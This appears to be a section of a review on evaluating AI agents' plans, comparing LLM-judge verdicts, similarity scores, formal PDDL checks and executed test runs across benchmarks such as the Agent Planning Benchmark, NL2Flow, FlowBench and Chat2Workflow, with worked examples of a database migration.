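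Language models can do some of the sorting of actions and reasons into categories. For *DRACULA*, a Claude model proposed categories from samples of each researcher's data, two authors revised them, and a Gemini model assigned every action and reason to a category. An author checked a random sample and agreed with 98% of the assignments for actions and 90% for reasons. The sorting also uncovered 95 supposed rejections whose stated reasons favoured the action. However, an author who sees the model's answer first may be more likely to accept it than one who labels the case independently.

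Evaluations should report agreement between readers for each category of fault, because high overall agreement can hide disagreement about a rare but important category. Suppose two readers each find four plans with a late safeguard among 100, but only two of these plans are the same. The readers agree about 96 of the 100 plans, yet each found only half of the other's cases. If they miss faults independently, each finds about half of all the late safeguards, so there are about eight in total. Together they found six, which leaves about two that neither noticed. The real total is probably higher, because a fault that is hard for one reader to see is usually hard for the other.

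Plans that don't fit the categories can help readers improve them. Suppose a new plan also checks the copy after users switch over, but gives them read-only access until the check is finished. Users might briefly see wrong records, but they can't add work that a later restore would erase. The readers would have to redefine a late safeguard as one that comes after users can change the data, and recheck the plans they had already marked.

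## Agent Planning Benchmark: a language model judges whether a plan would work

Once readers have agreed on categories of fault, a language model can apply them to thousands of plans. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Agent Planning Benchmark* with plans from twelve models. They told the judging model to decide whether each plan would accomplish its task, not how closely it resembled a reference plan.

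The benchmark has 4,209 cases, some with images or video. Each gives the model a request and a list of software tools, in one of five settings:

- In 1,109 cases, the model writes a complete plan before acting.
- In 900, it sees the results of earlier steps and chooses the next one, two or three.
- In 1,500, the list also contains irrelevant tools.
- In 300, a tool has just failed and a substitute is available.
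- In 400, the task is impossible and the right answer is to refuse.

A complete plan has a short summary and a series of tool calls, each with its inputs and a reason. The reference plans average 12.5 steps, about three times as many as WorFBench's. Sun and colleagues took requests from existing datasets and real users of an online agent and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 make many of them harder. Two of the authors checked every case in the first group.

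### Correctness, severity and six types of error

The judge decides whether a plan is correct, grades it from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, and marks which of six types of error it contains. A plan can contain more than one type. The examples below illustrate the types using the database move.

| Type | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | Misunderstands the goal | Upgrades the old server instead of moving the database |
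| E2 | Incomplete, or stops too early | Never switches users over |
| E3 | Violates a constraint | Takes the database offline when the request forbids it |
| E4 | Logic error | Checks the copy after users have switched |
| E5 | Misuses a tool | Uses a backup tool to redirect users |
| E6 | Hallucination | Calls a tool that isn't on the list |

Sun and colleagues instruct the judge to check whether the plan reaches the goal, respects the constraints, and has the information each step needs by the time it runs. E4 requires a real defect, such as a missing prerequisite or circular dependencies between steps. Differing from the reference plan is not an error in itself, so a valid alternative can be judged error-free.

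One of GPT-5's plans contains a fault that step matching would probably miss. The user wanted to buy the toy cars in a picture for three nephews, plus enough extra cars for each to get the same number. The plan worked out how many extra cars to buy, but calculated the price of only the cars in the picture. If the picture showed four cars, the user would need six but get the price of four. The judge marked this as E4.

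Models with similar overall results also differ in the types of errors they make. The judge passed 19.5% of GPT-4o's complete plans and 22.5% of Qwen3-VL-32B's. GPT-4o left out part of the task more often (33.5% of plans, compared with 17.0% for the Qwen model), while the Qwen model hallucinated more often (24.6%, compared with 9.3%). GPT-5 did best of the twelve models, all from 2025 or earlier, with 74.5% correct.

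### How often the judge agrees with people

Sun and colleagues labelled 720 plans themselves and compared several judges' verdicts with these labels. The published precision and recall imply how many plans the researchers passed (413) and failed (307), and how many mistakes of each kind the judges made.

| Judge | Agreement | Bad plans passed, of 307 | Good plans failed, of 413 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
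| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.2% | 44 | 12 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 89.6% | 42 | 33 | 0.79 |
| GPT-5 | 88.6% | 28 | 54 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, no reference plan | 80.8% | 96 | 42 | 0.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78.6% | 114 | 40 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 75.1% | 88 | 91 | 0.49 |

Sun and colleagues chose Gemini 3 Pro as their main judge. It was lenient, passing 14% of the bad plans but failing only 3% of the good ones. GPT-5 was stricter, so it might suit a team that wants to avoid running bad plans, even if that means rechecking some good ones.

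Gemini 3 Pro passed more than twice as many bad plans without the reference plan as with it. So even a judge told to ignore resemblance to the reference finds many faults by comparing the plan with a working solution. A team with a new task usually has no such solution, so 80.8% is a better guide to what it can expect.

Gemini 3 Pro's agreement on error types was 89.7%, which is less impressive than it sounds because some errors are rare. In the main results, each of the six types occurs in about 5% of GPT-5's complete plans on average. A judge that never reported an error would therefore be right about 95% of the time on GPT-5's plans, and about 77% of the time on GPT-4o's, where errors are more common.

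### Fifty-four valid alternatives

While labelling the plans, Sun and colleagues identified 54 correct ones that differed from the reference plan. Gemini 3 Pro agreed with people on 50 of them, or 92.6%. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 82% to 97%.

All 54 plans are correct, so they test only whether the judge rejects good plans, and a judge that accepted every plan would get a perfect score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with people on 51 of the 54, more than Gemini 3 Pro did, but it accepted more than a third of the bad plans in the full set. A better test would add plans that differ from the reference and fail, and plans that, like plan C, resemble the reference but are unsafe.

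Gemini 3 Pro wrongly rejected 7% of the valid alternatives and 2% of the 213 correct plans that followed the reference solution. Each percentage represents four plans, so the difference could be due to chance, but it is consistent with the reference plan still influencing the verdict.

### Running plans revised with the judge's feedback

Sun and colleagues also tested whether the feedback improves the results when an agent carries out the plan. They used 200 tasks from each of two tool-use benchmarks, ToolSandbox and τ²-bench. A model wrote a plan, Gemini 3 Pro criticised it, and the model revised it once. The same agent setup then ran both versions. The table shows the results before and after revision.

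| Benchmark and model | Plans judged correct | Result of running the plan |
|---|---|---|
| ToolSandbox, GPT-4o | 61.5% → 84.5% | 79.2 → 83.3 |
| ToolSandbox, Qwen3-VL-235B | 75.5% → 88.0% | 79.1 → 84.6 |
| ToolSandbox, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.5% → 92.0% | 86.0 → 89.4 |
| τ²-bench, GPT-4o | 35.0% → 65.5% | 0.56 → 0.63 |
| τ²-bench, Qwen3-VL-235B | 32.5% → 62.5% | 0.58 → 0.61 |
| τ²-bench, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.0% → 83.5% | 0.62 → 0.69 |

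The revised plans did better in all six comparisons. This is the most direct evidence that the judge's criticism identifies real flaws in the plans, although the ToolSandbox result measures how closely a run matches the expected one.

The judge's verdicts improved much more than the task results. On τ²-bench, the share of Gemini 2.5 Flash's plans that the judge passed nearly doubled, while the average reward rose by 0.07. Task results depend on more than the plan, and the models revised their plans to meet the same criteria that the judge then applied.

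The critic also saw hidden reference solutions, which most teams would not have. Sun and colleagues forbade it to reveal any steps, but even a general comment that a plan skips a check gives away part of the solution. They did not compare these revisions with ones made without feedback, so some of the gain could come from having a second attempt.

In a separate test, the models or a Claude critic reviewed plans without running them. Giving the reviewer the list of error types helped. When one InternVL model reviewed its own complete plans, the share judged correct rose from 22.0% to 51.3% with the list, but only to 28.7% without it. Since the judge used the same error types, part of the gain could come from writing plans to suit the judge.

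When the models reviewed single next steps instead, their scores fell in 10 of 12 comparisons. In one published example of a harmful review, the original step correctly converted predictions such as "5-15 years" into numbers. The review suggested skipping the conversion to save time, and the revised step used numbers that no earlier step had produced.

### Judges with other questions

Researchers also use LLM judges to measure how closely a plan resembles a gold plan. *PLAN-TUNING* (2025) trains small models to plan solutions to mathematics problems. Gemini 2.0 Flash rates each plan's resemblance from 0 to 1, and training adds this rating to the reward. A correct final answer adds 2, twice the most that resemblance can add. With this extra reward, a small Qwen3 model improved from 84.3% to 86.6% on school problems but fell from 17.7% to 15.2% on competition problems.

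The same project used another automatic judge to select training plans by their coherence and logic, but a high score evidently did not guarantee that a plan would work. A model trained on the plans that passed solved 83.3% of the school problems and 22.7% of the competition problems. When the researchers also required each plan to have led to the right answer, these shares rose to 87.1% and 32.1%.

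In *From Intent to Execution*, Athrey, Pishehvar and colleagues (2026) wanted a judge that would overcome a weakness of ROUGE and BERTScore, which penalise plans that split or merge steps. Their judge accepts different wording but counts a full match only if the plan has the same steps as the reference in the same order. On TaskBench's everyday tasks, 65% of plans matched in full. The judge also compares each plan with its reference position by position, and on average 0.805 of the steps matched. Over all three kinds of task, 59.3% of plans matched in full, and on average 0.742 of the steps matched.

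This judge pairs steps by position, as WorkflowPerturb did for BERTScore. Splitting one step therefore misaligns all the later ones, which is a weakness the judge was meant to remove.

*Tool-Aware Planning in Contact Center AI* (Nathan, Guha and Kumar, 2026) evaluates plans that answer business questions about customer calls using a database and call transcripts. It scores the plans on seven criteria, with a separate prompt for each: whether each tool suits its instruction, the format is valid, each step is a single operation, the plan answers the whole question, the dependencies are right, no work is repeated, and the plan uses both sources of data where it should.

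A weighted total combines the seven scores. Nathan and colleagues chose the weights so that, among the last three revisions of a plan, later ones would score higher. An automatic loop produced the revisions, and experts checked the final one. The weights have little effect on how models rank. With equal weights, the ranking of 14 models had a correlation of at least 0.89 with the original ranking.

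The question given to the judge matters much more. Nathan and colleagues also had the same judge, Claude Sonnet 4, count how many steps matched the reference plan. On this measure, o3-mini ranked first of the 14 models, with 49.75% of its plans rated very good or better, but it ranked thirteenth on the seven criteria. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first on the seven criteria, but only 19.8% of its plans got one of the top two ratings for matching. Across all 14 models, the two rankings correlate at about 0.44.

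A small test of the final answers suggests that using a plan can be worse than using none. Answers based on human-checked plans had a win rate of 58.7%, compared with 42.75% for answers without a plan and 33.3% for answers based on model-written plans. An LLM also judged these answers.

Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, judge plans without a reference as part of evaluating an agent's whole run. Their plan-quality judge extracts the plan from the record and decides whether it is the best possible one, with as few subtasks as necessary and the most suitable tool for each. This is a harder question than whether the plan would work, and repeated runs of this judge agreed less with each other (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.628) than repeated runs of any of the other five judges on the same tasks.

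Rewriting the prompt raised alpha to 0.814. But Jia and colleagues selected prompts for lower variation between runs, which can make a judge more consistent without making it more accurate. On a three-point scale, the original judge gave the same score as a person for 69.5% of runs.

The judge was 92.5% accurate at identifying errors in plan quality, but it would have scored 95.0% by never reporting a bad plan. Only 14 of the 281 errors in the test set concerned the quality of the plan. The judge found 10 of them and raised 17 false alarms. Some of the false alarms may have been real errors, though, because Jia and colleagues found that the original annotations were incomplete.

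### One plan under six questions

The table shows the results of applying each judge's instructions by hand to plan B, with plan A as the reference. Plan B is sound and moves the database by replication.

| Question | Source | Likely verdict on plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Would the plan do the task? | Sun and colleagues, complete plans | Correct, if the tools include replication |
| Could this step fail? | Sun and colleagues, next steps | Incorrect, because replication could fall behind |
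| How similar is it to plan A? | *PLAN-TUNING* | A low or middling score |
| Are the steps and their order the same? | Athrey and colleagues | No match, 0 of 4 positions |
| How many steps match plan A's? | Nathan and colleagues | "Extremely bad", or "bad" if the two checks match |
| Is it the best possible plan? | Jia and colleagues | Depends on the size of the database and the downtime users will accept |

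Position-by-position matching would give the risky plan C 2 out of 4, because its first two steps are the same as plan A's.

The first two rows come from the same benchmark. The judge looks for actual defects in complete plans. Under the prompt for next steps, it must also count any potential failure as an error, but must not penalise valid alternatives. A cautious judge could use the first instruction to fail almost any step and the second to pass the same step.

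The question also changes when Sun and colleagues add irrelevant tools, because they tell the judge to fail any plan that uses one, even if the task would still succeed. GPT-5's plan for a study of invasive fish got a grade of 1 without the extra tools. With them, its plan called an irrelevant tool that looks up species classifications, and the grade fell to 0, though the call may only have wasted time. GPT-5's correctness fell from 77.3% to 55.4% in this setting, but some of the failed plans might still have worked.

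### Self-preference, length and position

Gemini 3 Pro, the judge, did not favour its own plans over those of most other models. It passed 81.7% of its own 60 plans in the labelled set, while people passed 78.3% of them, a difference of 3.3 percentage points, or two plans. Across all twelve models, its pass rate was on average 3.9 points higher than people's.

However, the judge was 1.7 points too harsh on GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro's closest rival. People put GPT-5 ahead by 8.3 points, but the judge put it ahead by only 3.3. The five-point difference amounts to three plans and could easily be chance, but it is larger than the 2.7 points by which Gemini 3 Pro beat GPT-5 at choosing next steps in the main results. A judge from a third company would be safer for comparing two models this close.

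Claude Sonnet 4, Nathan and colleagues' judge, showed no obvious preference for its own plans, which it ranked ninth of 14 on the seven criteria. But when GPT-5 judged a sample of the plans, the overall ranking had a correlation of only 0.60 with Claude's, so replacing the judge changed the ranking more than replacing the weights did.

A judge may score an answer higher just for being longer, or it may miss faults in a long text. Missed faults don't seem to be a severe problem in Sun and colleagues' benchmark. If they were, the longest tasks should have looked easy for every model, but the share of GPT-4o's plans that passed fell from 36% for tasks of up to five steps to 4% for tasks of more than 20, while GPT-5's stayed at 75% or more. These figures don't rule out that the judge favors longer explanations, which it also receives because every tool call comes with a reason.

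Records of whole runs are much longer than plans. In Jia and colleagues' test set, a single general judge found at most 154 of the 281 errors, while their specialised judges together found 267. Each specialised judge has less to look for, but using several judges also creates more chances for a false alarm.

Position bias is a judge's tendency, when choosing between two plans, to favour whichever comes first or whichever comes second. Suppose a judge picks the first plan in 40% of pairs regardless of content, and chooses correctly in 80% of the rest. If the better plan comes first half the time, the judge will be right in only 68% of pairs. The judges above avoid this bias by grading each plan separately. When a judge compares two plans directly, the evaluator can give the plans neutral labels, run every pair in both orders and count a win only if the verdict stays the same.

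### Workable plans and promising research

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gave models a harder choice, between two proposals for AI safety research. The best model matched the experts' labels on about 55 of 92 pairs (60%), compared with an estimated 77% for people. Random guessing would match 55 or more about 4% of the time, and this was the best of several models, so the result is weak evidence of any skill.

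Newer models did no better when Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026. Two scored near chance (50%), and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. With 92 pairs, random variation alone can produce a score somewhat below 50%.

These results aren't directly comparable with Gemini 3 Pro's 92.2%, because one test involves judging whether a single plan is correct and the other involves choosing the better of two proposals. Still, several differences probably make plans with listed tools easier to judge.

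Removing the reference plan lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score by more than 11 percentage points, and nobody can supply a reference result for research that hasn't been done.

The benchmark gives the judge a list of what each tool does and what inputs it needs, and instructs the planning model to assume that every tool works. So the judge can find an invented tool or a missing input from the text alone. A research proposal is harder to judge because its promise depends on whether the idea is true and whether the result would matter, and the text may contain no evidence about either. Si and colleagues found that expert reviewers face the same difficulty.

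The labels also differ, because a missing input is a fault no matter who reads the plan, while two experts can prefer different proposals without either being wrong. The 77% estimate for people suggests that even a very good judge would fall well short of full agreement.

A closer comparison would give both kinds of judge the same kinds of question. For example, both could be asked whether a proposed experiment is possible with the listed data and equipment, and which of two workable plans an expert would choose.

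## Plans that are executed or formally checked

Running a plan shows what it does, while reading it, scoring it or comparing it with another plan only predicts that. If someone follows plan B and the new server ends up with all the data, it doesn't matter that plan B shares only one step with plan A. The evaluator needs no reference plan, similarity threshold or rule for matching steps, and every valid alternative can pass. A formal proof can also show what a plan does, without running it, if someone has described exactly what each step needs and does.

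### A validity check by hand

*Scaling LLM Planning* (Kang, 2025) tests models on workflow problems that come with such a description. The test software, NL2Flow, writes each problem in PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), a standard notation for planning problems. A PDDL description gives the facts that are true at the start, the goal and the available actions. Any fact not listed as true at the start counts as false. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before it can run, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false.

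A program checks a plan by going through the plan's actions in order and keeping track of which facts are true. If an action's preconditions hold, the program updates the facts with the action's effects. If any precondition doesn't hold, the plan fails at that action.

Three actions from Kang's example of booking a business trip form a small planning problem. The goal is to run the visa application, and nothing is known at the start.

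| Action | Must be known before | Becomes known |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the user for a username | Nothing | Username |
| Travel lookup | Username | Name, address, employee ID, passport |
| Visa application | Passport, address | Visa |

In this order, the plan passes. The question supplies the username for the lookup, and the lookup supplies the passport and address for the application. Suppose the system may also ask the user for the passport and address directly. Other plans then get these verdicts, shown next to their F1 over steps with the first plan as the reference:

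| Plan | F1 over steps | Can run | Reaches the goal | Shortest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask username, travel lookup, visa application | 1.00 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ask passport, ask address, visa application | 0.33 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ask username, ask passport, travel lookup, visa application | 0.86 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ask username, travel lookup | 0.80 | Yes | No | No |
| Ask username, visa application, travel lookup | 1.00 | No | No | No |

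Kang calls a plan sound if it can run, valid if it also reaches the goal, and optimal if it does so at the lowest cost, which the test measures by length. The second plan is as good as the first but has the lowest F1. The last plan has a perfect F1 but fails at its second action.

### What NL2Flow found

Kang generated 2,296 problems, each with two to five tools and one or two goals, and tested nine open models from 2025 or earlier. On the solvable problems, the best model, Llama-3.1-405B, wrote sound plans 91% of the time, valid plans about 86% of the time and optimal plans 69% of the time, so about one in five of its valid plans was longer than necessary. The problems were easy, since none needed more than eight steps.

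The models were poor at recognising problems with no solution. Across all the problems, including the unsolvable ones, Llama-3.3-70B did best, with 77% valid plans. That fell to 60% when the prompt described the tools in a short list instead of full sentences. Two coding models never wrote a plan in the required format, so the software couldn't evaluate their plans.

The formal description is the harder requirement. NL2Flow creates the description first and generates the English from it, so the prompt states every input and output of every tool. Two models converted these prompts back into a structured description without omitting or inventing any element. A request to move a database contains far less information, and somebody has to decide which facts matter. If they leave out the requirement to check the copy before users switch over, the software will prove that plan C is valid.

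### Comparing outputs instead of workflows

An evaluator may still be able to run tools that nobody can describe formally. *FlowMind* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues for judging a workflow the way programmers test code, by giving it inputs and comparing its outputs with the expected ones.

Their main reason is that it is very difficult, even for experts, to decide whether two workflows are equivalent. Workflows can look different but do the same thing, or look alike but differ on unusual inputs. Suppose one workflow adds up the prices in an order and then adds 20% tax, while another taxes each item and then adds up the results. For three items at €10.00, both give €36.00. For three items at €0.99, rounding to the nearest cent makes the first total €3.56 and the second €3.57. Comparing workflows is even harder when they call business software whose inner workings nobody can inspect.

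FlowBench has 141 tasks in areas such as arithmetic and text processing, with 694 test cases. A workflow passes only if its output exactly matches the expected answer in every test for its task. In the best configuration, GPT-5 first solved the task with the tools and then wrote a workflow from the record of its steps. It produced a valid workflow graph for 81% of the tasks but passed all the tests for only 35.5%. When GPT-4.1 planned first, it produced valid graphs for 97% of the tasks and passed all the tests for 24.1%.

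GPT-5's workflows tended to pass either all of a task's tests or none. They passed 36.9% of the individual tests, barely more than the share of tasks on which they passed every test. If tasks have similar numbers of tests, the workflows that failed a task passed only about 2% of its tests. A workflow that mishandled only unusual inputs would have passed some tests, so most of the failed workflows had a fault that affected every run. That fault could sometimes be as minor as the format of the answer, because outputs must match the expected answers exactly.

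Liu and colleagues use structural comparison only to find out why a workflow failed. They have a strong model turn a known solution into a reference workflow. They then compare the two workflows' steps, arrows, branch conditions and possible paths. If the workflow being tested fails only on empty lists, for example, the comparison could reveal that it lacks a branch for them. A structural difference is much easier to interpret once a test has shown that the workflow is wrong.

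### Workflows that look right and don't run

*Chat2Workflow* measures how often a workflow has the right form but doesn't perform its task. Models build workflows for Dify, a platform where companies connect ready-made components, and revise the workflows as the user's requests change. The benchmark has 79 requests, each with three test cases.

A workflow passes the first stage if it loads on the platform, has the requested inputs and outputs, contains the essential components and is consistent according to an LLM judge. The second stage runs it on the test cases and checks the results.

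| Model | Right form | Right result |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.2% | 60.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.3% | 48.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 67.5% | 47.4% |
| GLM-4.6 | 62.5% | 35.0% |
| Kimi K2 Instruct | 36.3% | 24.6% |

All 15 models scored lower on results than on form. GLM-4.6 had the largest gap, at 27 percentage points on average and 47 on education tasks. On tasks for software developers, it scored higher than the newer GLM-4.7 on form (45.8% to 41.7%), but only 5.6% of its results were right, compared with 19.5% for GLM-4.7.

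The first stage is still a good guide to which models are better. Across all 15 models, the published averages for form and results have a rank correlation of about 0.96. Some of this correlation is automatic, because a workflow that doesn't load can't produce a right result. But loading and looking consistent is only weak evidence that a single workflow from GLM-4.6 produces a right result.

The executed plans still needed a judge because many of the tasks have open-ended outputs, such as written reports. GPT-5.1 decided whether these outputs met the request. Three volunteers reviewed samples of its verdicts and unanimously accepted 97.2% of those on form and 93.1% of those on results.

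### Robot plans measured both ways

In *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution*, Kim, Trevithick and colleagues (2026) measured both similarity and success for three planning models. Each model saw pictures of a simulated kitchen and wrote a plan for a task such as putting fruit from a cabinet into a bowl. A learned controller, which turns camera images and an instruction into movements, then carried out the plan one instruction at a time.

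Fable 5 scored each step's similarity to the reference plan from 0 to 1 over 30 scenes. Kim and colleagues also ran 240 attempts for each combination of planner and controller. The four controllers differed only in the descriptions used to train them.

| Measure | Opus 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to reference plans | 0.886 | 0.855 | 0.895 |
| Same number of steps as the reference | 29 of 30 | 25 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
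| Success, basic controller | 34.6% | 32.5% | 39.2% |
| Success, trained on varied wording | 37.1% | 35.0% | 41.7% |
| Success, trained on several levels of detail | 41.3% | 40.0% | 44.6% |
| Success, trained on both | 48.8% | 46.7% | 49.2% |

Fable 5 ranks first, Opus 5 second and Gemini 3.1 Pro third, both on similarity and with each of the four controllers. Opus 5 ranks first by number of steps. When Fable 5 reworded all the plans, the order stayed the same with three controllers, but Opus 5 scored slightly higher than Fable 5 with the controller trained on several levels of detail.

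This agreement is weak evidence that similarity predicts success. With only three planners, two unrelated measures would rank them in the same order one time in six. The four controllers all used the same plans, so their results aren't four separate confirmations. With the best controller, Fable 5 leads Opus 5 by only one attempt out of 240, and its lead on similarity comes from scores it gave itself.

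The success rates also depend heavily on how well the robot carries out the plans. Even with the best controller, the reference plans succeeded in only 52.5% of attempts, although the simulator signaled exactly when to move on to the next instruction. For the models' plans, another model inferred this from camera images. Fable 5's plans succeeded in 39.2% to 49.2% of attempts, depending on the controller. This 10-point range is larger than the gap between any two planners with the same controller.

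Rewording Fable 5's plans without changing their goals lowered their success rate with the basic controller from 39.2% to 35.0%. Kim and colleagues also warn that high similarity scores don't establish that two plans are functionally equivalent. A more informative test would compare many plans for the same scene, using the same controller, to see whether the more similar ones succeed more often.

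### Other evidence on scores and success

Other studies have compared plan scores with results, though most scored a plan's quality or structure rather than its similarity to a reference plan. WorFBench's test with other agents and the Agent Planning Benchmark's runs of revised plans both suggest that better plans help, but neither shows how well a plan's score predicts its result.

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) compares plans' judged quality with their success on individual tasks. The correlation was never stronger than 0.181, so quality scores accounted for at most about 3% of the variation in success. With DeepSeek-V4 in the household simulator ALFWorld, plans written as a simple sequence received the highest quality score, 2.84, and succeeded 64% of the time. Plans organised as a search scored lower, at 2.53, but succeeded 91% of the time. A search plan may look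 less tidy but suit a house where the agent doesn't know where things are.

Structural scores can also rank models misleadingly. In *MCPGen* (2026), models extended existing workflows and wrote the code to run them. GPT-4o-mini scored 67.3% for its chain of tools, above Claude Haiku's 56.3%, but had the lowest success rate of all the models, at 6%. Gemini Pro was best on both measures, with 76.3% and 57%. A workflow needed the right tools to succeed, but the data passed between them and the code that ran them also had to work.

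*DynaCI* (Ditty, Chavan and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence more favourable to similarity. It describes a tool that watches the commands developers run on their own computers and turns them into GitHub workflows. On 50 Python projects, the tool's workflows resembled the developers' own more closely than those of two earlier tools, one of them from Mastropaolo and colleagues. They also did better when Ditty and colleagues checked them by hand: 56% had no missing functionality, while every workflow from the earlier tools needed changes. The tool's average F1 against the developers' workflows was only 62%, even though more than half of its workflows were complete. These averages don't show whether the complete workflows were also the most similar.

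Similarity may work better for some kinds of task than for others. *Sherlock* (2025) describes a system that starts later steps while a verifier is still checking an earlier answer. If the verifier changes the answer, the system must determine whether the difference is large enough to redo the later steps. Cosine similarity identified equivalent answers with an AUROC of about 0.7 for tasks involving instructions or tools, but did no better than chance for code and mathematics, so for those tasks the system redoes the later steps after any change.

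### How near a failed plan came

A pass-or-fail result treats a plan with one misplaced step the same as a plan that makes no sense. *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* tries to distinguish them by counting the actions that would have to be added, removed or repaired to make a plan valid. The 2025 version of the study tested models on block-stacking puzzles and also tried simple automatic repairs, such as reordering actions or swapping the blocks they refer to.

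| Model | Valid plans | Valid after simple repairs | Average edits needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2 Flash | 26% | 30% | 5.13 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 27% | 42% | 3.75 |
| o3-mini | 79% | 99% | 0.85 |
| o4-mini | 94% | 95% | 0.27 |

Gemini 2 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku had almost the same success rate, but Claude's failed plans were closer to working. Nearly all of o3-mini's failed plans were close to working. A team that has a person or program to correct plans might reasonably choose a different model from a team that doesn't.

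Invalid plans that are almost correct seem to have become rarer. In the 2026 revision, simple repairs were much less effective on newer models' plans, and 58.3% of invalid plans broke a rule at the first action. On average, a plan could run for 3.55 actions before it broke a rule or ended, while the shortest solutions averaged 9.47 actions.

Counting edits has some of the same problems as similarity scores because it needs reference plans. Even with the revision's five reference plans, a plan that nearly matches a sixth solution would be scored as further from valid than it is. Like similarity scores, the count does not measure consequences.

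Giving credit for each action that can run has a different weakness. It can favour plans that stop too early, because a short plan has fewer chances to break a rule. In *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (2025), a fairly high share of the actions in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's plans could run, but only 41.9% of the plans reached the goal. The plans averaged 17 actions, less than half as many as those from a conventional planning program. Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its thinking mode wrote longer plans with a lower share of actions that could run, but 63.4% of them reached the goal.

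### Lucky successes, side effects and cost

If one copy in a hundred is damaged, Plan C would work in 99 moves out of 100 despite checking the copy too late, and there is a 95% chance that five test runs would all succeed. An evaluator would need 299 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Damaging the copy on purpose and seeing what the plan does is a better test, but someone has to think of the danger first, just as they would to write a formal description.

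The same applies to FlowBench, which has about five tests per task. A workflow that gives the wrong answer for 10% of inputs would pass five randomly chosen tests 59% of the time.

Tests that check only the end result can also miss harm in plans other than plan C. A plan could move the data correctly but leave an unprotected copy on a shared drive. To catch this, the evaluator has to specify both what the plan must achieve and what it must not change, and inspect the state after each step.

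A success rate also doesn't measure a plan's efficiency. NL2Flow's optimality test does this for simple workflows by counting steps, but the shortest plan isn't always the one a user wants. Removing both the backup and the check from plan A would make it shorter and, as long as nothing went wrong, just as successful.

When people carry out a plan, they may correct it without saying so. An experienced administrator who received plan C might check the copy before switching users over, and the plan would get credit for the administrator's judgement. Evaluators can partly avoid this by having the person record every departure from the written steps.

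### Plans that can't be tried first

Some plans can't be tested before someone has to choose between them. An administrator can rehearse a database move on spare servers, but a government can't try out a pension reform and then undo its effects. Doctors can carry out only one care plan for a patient at a time, so they never see what another plan would have done over the same period. If the patient recovers, they can't be sure whether the plan helped or the patient would have recovered anyway. Judging the plan then requires many similar patients and a comparison group.

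Evaluators can test a research plan by carrying it out, as Si and colleagues did, but this is often most of the work of the research project. The result also depends on the researcher who carries out the plan, so an idea that failed might have succeeded with someone else.

Parts of such plans can still be tested. Software can check whether a research plan's dataset exists and is large enough, whether a care plan combines drugs that interact, or whether a policy's budget adds up. A pilot can test whether people turn up for a new service before a government pays for it everywhere. These checks can rule out unworkable plans, but choosing among the rest still depends on people's judgement of what would happen and which outcomes they prefer.
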